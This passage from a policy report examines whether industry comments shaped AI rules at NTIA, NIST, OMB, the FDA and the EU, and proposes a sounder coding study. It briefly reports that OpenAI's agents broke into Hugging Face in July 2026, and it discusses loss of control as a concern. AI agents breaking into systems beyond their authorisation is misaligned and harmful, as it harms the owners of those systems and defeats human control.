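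The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in 2013 that a match between a text and an industry's wishes does not by itself establish capture. Officials may already have wanted the same thing, or the industry may have asked for what it knew it would get, which may explain the overlap that Karakanta and colleagues found between companies' letters and the Action Plan. Someone who alleges capture also has to show that the industry caused the match and that the public would have been better off with a different text.

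### Did NTIA ignore its commenters?

Susan Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, accuses officials of not listening, a simpler charge than capture. In *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), she examined NTIA's 2024 consultation on models with openly available weights. She counted 326 distinct comments, of which individuals sent 241, firms 30 and trade associations nine. NTIA had asked 52 questions, and most people answered only one or two. She concluded that NTIA did not respond to the comments and that its final report contained no details about them.

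In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA counted 332 comments and wrote that it had based its findings "in large part on this feedback". The endnotes support this. One quotes 17 commenters on marginal risk, including Meta, Microsoft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Another, on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, quotes the Center for AI Policy's estimate of about a year and a half, a company's estimate of six months to a year, and Meta's view that nobody could give a general figure.

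Aaronson has a stronger case on the narrower point that NTIA's report has no chapter on who commented and what they wanted, whereas OMB answered its comments subject by subject. NTIA also cancelled a discussion with her about the consultation.

A quotation also doesn't prove that the commenter persuaded NTIA. On March 21, 2024, six days before the comment period closed, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that his agency had already learned the importance of marginal risk. Officials may have learned this from early letters, or the 17 quotations may show commenters' support for a view that officials already held.

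NTIA, by contrast, put loss of control in an endnote, called the risk "as-yet speculative", and explained that AI agents could not yet perform complex or open-ended tasks on their own. That was a reasonable description in July 2024, but two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, extended the argument to three countries. Australia received 510 submissions on its AI discussion paper, the United States 326 in the NTIA docket, and Colombia 73 on its AI roadmap. They asked how each government reached the public, what materials it provided, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They found no working dialogue between officials and citizens in any of the three.

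Their American case repeats the mistake about NTIA's report. They also complain that less than one percent of each population replied, but that standard is unreasonable because one percent of Americans is more than three million people. Their figures on participation are more useful. Academics sent 42 of Colombia's 73 responses, so who responds can vary greatly with how a government asks. Neither paper follows a particular concern from the comments into the final text.

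### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and colleagues defined 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15 percent.

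The researchers say that the figure of 249 does not measure how much capture there is. Members of the research group had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports sampled from periods around AI summits and the EU negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters reports, so the choice of articles strongly affected the result.

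Labelling was also difficult. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they agreed on none. They settled their differences by discussion, a legitimate method, but another pair might have settled them differently.

Birhane and colleagues also oversimplify in their short account of the EU code of practice, writing that it was "diluted at each stage" until human rights protections became optional. The code did generally get weaker, but the drafters strengthened the screening of human rights risks in the final text.

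### Seven proceedings side by side

None of this research shows which concerns about AI survive. The table lists 24 outcomes from seven proceedings, using the four levels of survival. Some concerns have no entry for some proceedings because they never came up there. The table leaves out the NRC, whose plan set goals only for its own staff. The FDA's entries describe drafts. "Not discussed" means that the concern does not appear in officials' or researchers' accounts of the comments.

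| Concern | Proceeding | How industry described it | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | White House Action Plan | National security risk that government should test for (Anthropic) | Recommended practice |
| Cyberattack | White House Action Plan | Threat to counter by sharing intelligence (True Ventures) | Recommended practice |
| Loss of control | White House Action Plan | Question of securing highly agentic models (Anthropic) | Recommended practice, as research |
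| Failure of critical systems | White House Action Plan | Risk of particular uses (IBM) | Recommended practice |
| CBRN misuse, cyberattack | NTIA report on open weights | Marginal risk (Meta, Microsoft) | Recommended practice, as monitoring |
| Loss of control | NTIA report on open weights | Loophole covering almost any AI (ICLE, a think tank) | Mention only |
| CBRN misuse, cyberattack | NIST misuse guidance | Marginal risk (the Chamber, SIIA) | Recommended practice |
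| Loss of control | NIST misuse guidance | Hardly discussed | Mention only |
| Failure of critical systems | NIST misuse guidance | Hardly discussed | Absent |
| Loss of control | NIST request on AI agents | Security problem, such as "rogue action" (Frontier Model Forum) | Recommended practice |
| Failure of critical systems | OMB memoranda | Definitions that could catch harmless uses | Binding duty |
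| CBRN misuse, cyberattack | OMB memoranda | Not discussed | Mention only |
| Loss of control | OMB memoranda | Not discussed | Absent |
| Failure of critical systems | FDA drafts | Accepted, within a narrow scope (PhRMA, BIO) | Recommended practice |
| Cyberattack | FDA drafts | Matter for separate guidance (MDMA) | Mention only |
| CBRN misuse, loss of control | FDA drafts | Not discussed | Absent |
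| CBRN misuse, cyberattack, loss of control | EU AI Act | Seldom raised in 2020 and 2021; later, resistance to binding rules for models | Binding duty |
| Failure of critical systems | EU AI Act | Unclear boundary of "high-risk" (many respondents) | Binding duty, postponed |

In 15 of the 24 outcomes, officials at least advised someone to act on the concern. The rate was lowest for loss of control, at three of seven proceedings.

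### Five candidate predictors

**National security wording.** Weapons and cyberattacks, the two concerns American companies most readily describe as threats to the nation, reached at least a recommended practice everywhere except at OMB and the FDA. Loss of control also rose once NIST asked about it as a security question. But the wording is hard to separate from the concern, since a nerve agent is a security matter whatever a company calls it. Loss of control is the best test because people describe it in several ways, but the results conflict. The White House kept it as a research problem, while the EU created a binding duty to address "loss of control" by name, in a law that does not cover national security. Officials also often chose the wording before anyone commented, as NIST did when it limited its questions on AI agents to security.

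**Ease of measurement.** Ease of measurement seems to affect the form of a rule, such as the EU's threshold based on training computation, more than its subject. Researchers can test for cyberattack risks much more safely than for CBRN misuse, but the two concerns had the same outcome in every proceeding except the FDA's, where cybersecurity was mentioned and weapons were not. In the EU code, discrimination met the drafters' published test of measurability but was still removed from the list, while loss of control stayed on.

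**Fit with the body's legal powers** is the best predictor. Six of the nine failures occurred at OMB and the FDA, where rules for agencies' own AI uses, or for evidence about drugs, left little room for a model's general dangers. Legal powers also explain the top of the scale, because only the EU and OMB could impose duties in these proceedings. But this predictor comes close to being true by definition, and it is little help in predicting what happens within a body's remit. NIST could have covered accidents in its misuse guidance and chose not to, then wrote about uncontrolled agents 21 months later. A commenter's claim about legal powers is a much weaker predictor than the powers themselves. NetChoice told NIST that the agency lacked the authority to write the misuse guidance, and NIST published a longer draft.

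**Agreement within industry.** Political scientist Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that she found agencies are more likely to change rules for coalitions of different types of organizations. Marginal risk fits this pattern. Companies that disagree about open models supported it, as did civil liberties groups and academics, and both NTIA and NIST adopted it. Anthropic was much more isolated in asking the White House for conditional mandatory testing, and did not get it. The EU code is a counterexample. Google and Microsoft were the only companies known to have asked for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the drafters took it off the required list. Agreement can also follow from what officials have already said, since a company that had heard Davidson's speech knew which argument NTIA would welcome.

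**Appeal to existing frameworks.** Commenters on AI agents asked NIST to build on its older documents, and the October 2026 guide uses NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The EU code's duties on weapons resemble the safety frameworks that large developers had already published. But appealing to existing frameworks can also remove a concern. The code's chairs justified dropping discrimination partly by pointing to other EU laws that dealt with it, and device makers wanted the FDA to cut its cybersecurity section because separate guidance existed. Whether an existing framework helps seems to depend on whether officials use it to address the concern or as a reason to leave the concern to someone else.

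### Elections, incidents and private meetings

A change of government explains some outcomes regardless of the comments. President Trump ordered OMB to revise its memoranda, and the new versions no longer mention dual-use foundation models. But his administration has not dropped catastrophic risk entirely. NIST barely mentioned loss of control days before he took office, and gave detailed advice on it after he did.

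The break-in at Hugging Face happened between those two texts, so either the comments or the incident could have led to the new advice. ChatGPT's release makes it similarly hard to tell what led to the EU's rules on general-purpose models, though the French proposal predates the release.

Private lobbying is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out when a public comment appears to have influenced a rule. A company may have won an argument in a meeting and then repeated it in its comment, which would make the comment look effective. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews major rules and meets with outside groups during the review. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* summarizes a study by Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, who found that more lobbying at OIRA was associated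 with more extensive changes to rules, and that the process tended to favor business. The center campaigns for stronger regulation, so it has an interest in this finding.

Politicians can also limit companies' influence. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that congressional attention constrained interest groups but presidential attention did not.

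### Why so few cases cannot settle it

Suppose a researcher has 16 concerns from AI dockets, and companies described eight of them as national security threats. If six of those eight reach the final text but only two of the other eight do, the gap of 75 percent to 25 percent looks decisive.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, given that eight of the 16 survived. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight survive.

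- In 784 of them, the security group has exactly six survivors.
- In 64 it has seven, and in one it has all eight, which brings the total to 849.
- In another 849, the other group has six or more.

Of the 12,870 arrangements, 1,698 are at least as lopsided as the observed one, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.13. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference reliable. If one more security concern and one fewer of the others had survived, the value would have been 0.01. Two borderline coding decisions, such as whether advice to fund research counts as survival, could change the conclusion. The value would also be about 0.01 if the percentages were the same in 32 cases instead of 16.

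The real cases give weaker evidence than the invented ones because they are not independent. The 24 outcomes in the table come from seven proceedings, and concerns in the same proceeding share a government, a legal remit and often the same drafters. Seven proceedings are too few to separate five predictors and three rival explanations. Testing several predictors also makes a false positive more likely. If five useless predictors each have an independent 5 percent chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent.

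### A study that could do better

A better study would need more cases and a stricter way of coding them.

1. **Choose the proceedings first.** The researchers would list every proceeding on AI that has both a draft and a final text, before looking at any outcome. The 40 federal dockets that Tran and colleagues collected are a start, but many have led to no actual regulation, as they note, so the list would have to include EU texts and probably state rules. If the true survival rates were 60 percent and 40 percent, the researchers would need roughly 100 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if cases from one proceeding resembled each other.

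2. **Code single provisions.** The unit would be one thing that a draft tells or advises someone to do about one concern, such as "test the model for help with nerve agents". Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues for this unit over the whole document. The headline figure also gives a point of comparison, because a provision that disappears from an AI draft is less remarkable if most proposed obligations disappear anyway. The researchers must include provisions that nobody commented on. Fan and Yao found most EPA revisions there, and without them nobody can tell how often officials change a text unprompted.

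3. **Record what each commenter asked for.** Coders would mark whether a commenter wanted a provision kept, strengthened, narrowed or removed, and whether the comment described the concern fairly. They would also mark the five predictors. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, offers a model for the next step, which is to group commenters into coalitions and code by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. Grouping also prevents 20 members of one trade association from counting as 20 separate successes.

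4. **Use two coders who work separately.** Two people would code the comments without seeing the final text, and two others would code the texts without seeing the comments, so that nobody could read influence into a change they already knew about. Each pair would report its agreement before discussing differences. The usual measure is kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be. If two coders agree on 85 of 100 provisions and would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Tran and colleagues got 0.71 for finding citations, which is an easier task than judging whether a concern was narrowed.

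5. **Compare draft and final text.** For each provision, the coders would give the survival level in both versions and then note any change in scope, such as a cut in the number of models or companies it covers. When a provision has moved to another document, they would follow it there.

6. **Control for the rival explanations.** The researchers would record which government issued the final text, how long before it any major incident had occurred, how much attention Congress or Parliament had paid, and what officials had said before comments opened. Meeting logs and lobbying disclosures would give a partial measure of private contact. Comparing provisions within the same proceeding would remove the effects they all share, such as an election or a legal limit. It would not remove pressure aimed at one provision, like the two companies' request on discrimination.

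7. **Publish the plan and some predictions.** The researchers would say in advance which predictors they will test. NIST's misuse guidance and the FDA's two drafts were still unfinished at last report, which allows a harder test than explaining old results. In the FDA's drug docket, for example, BIO asked for low-risk models to be exempt from submitting a credibility plan, and the Duke-Margolis Institute asked the agency to clarify what it means by risk. If the pattern that *When Will They Listen?* found for economically important rules also holds for guidance, the request for clarification has the better chance.
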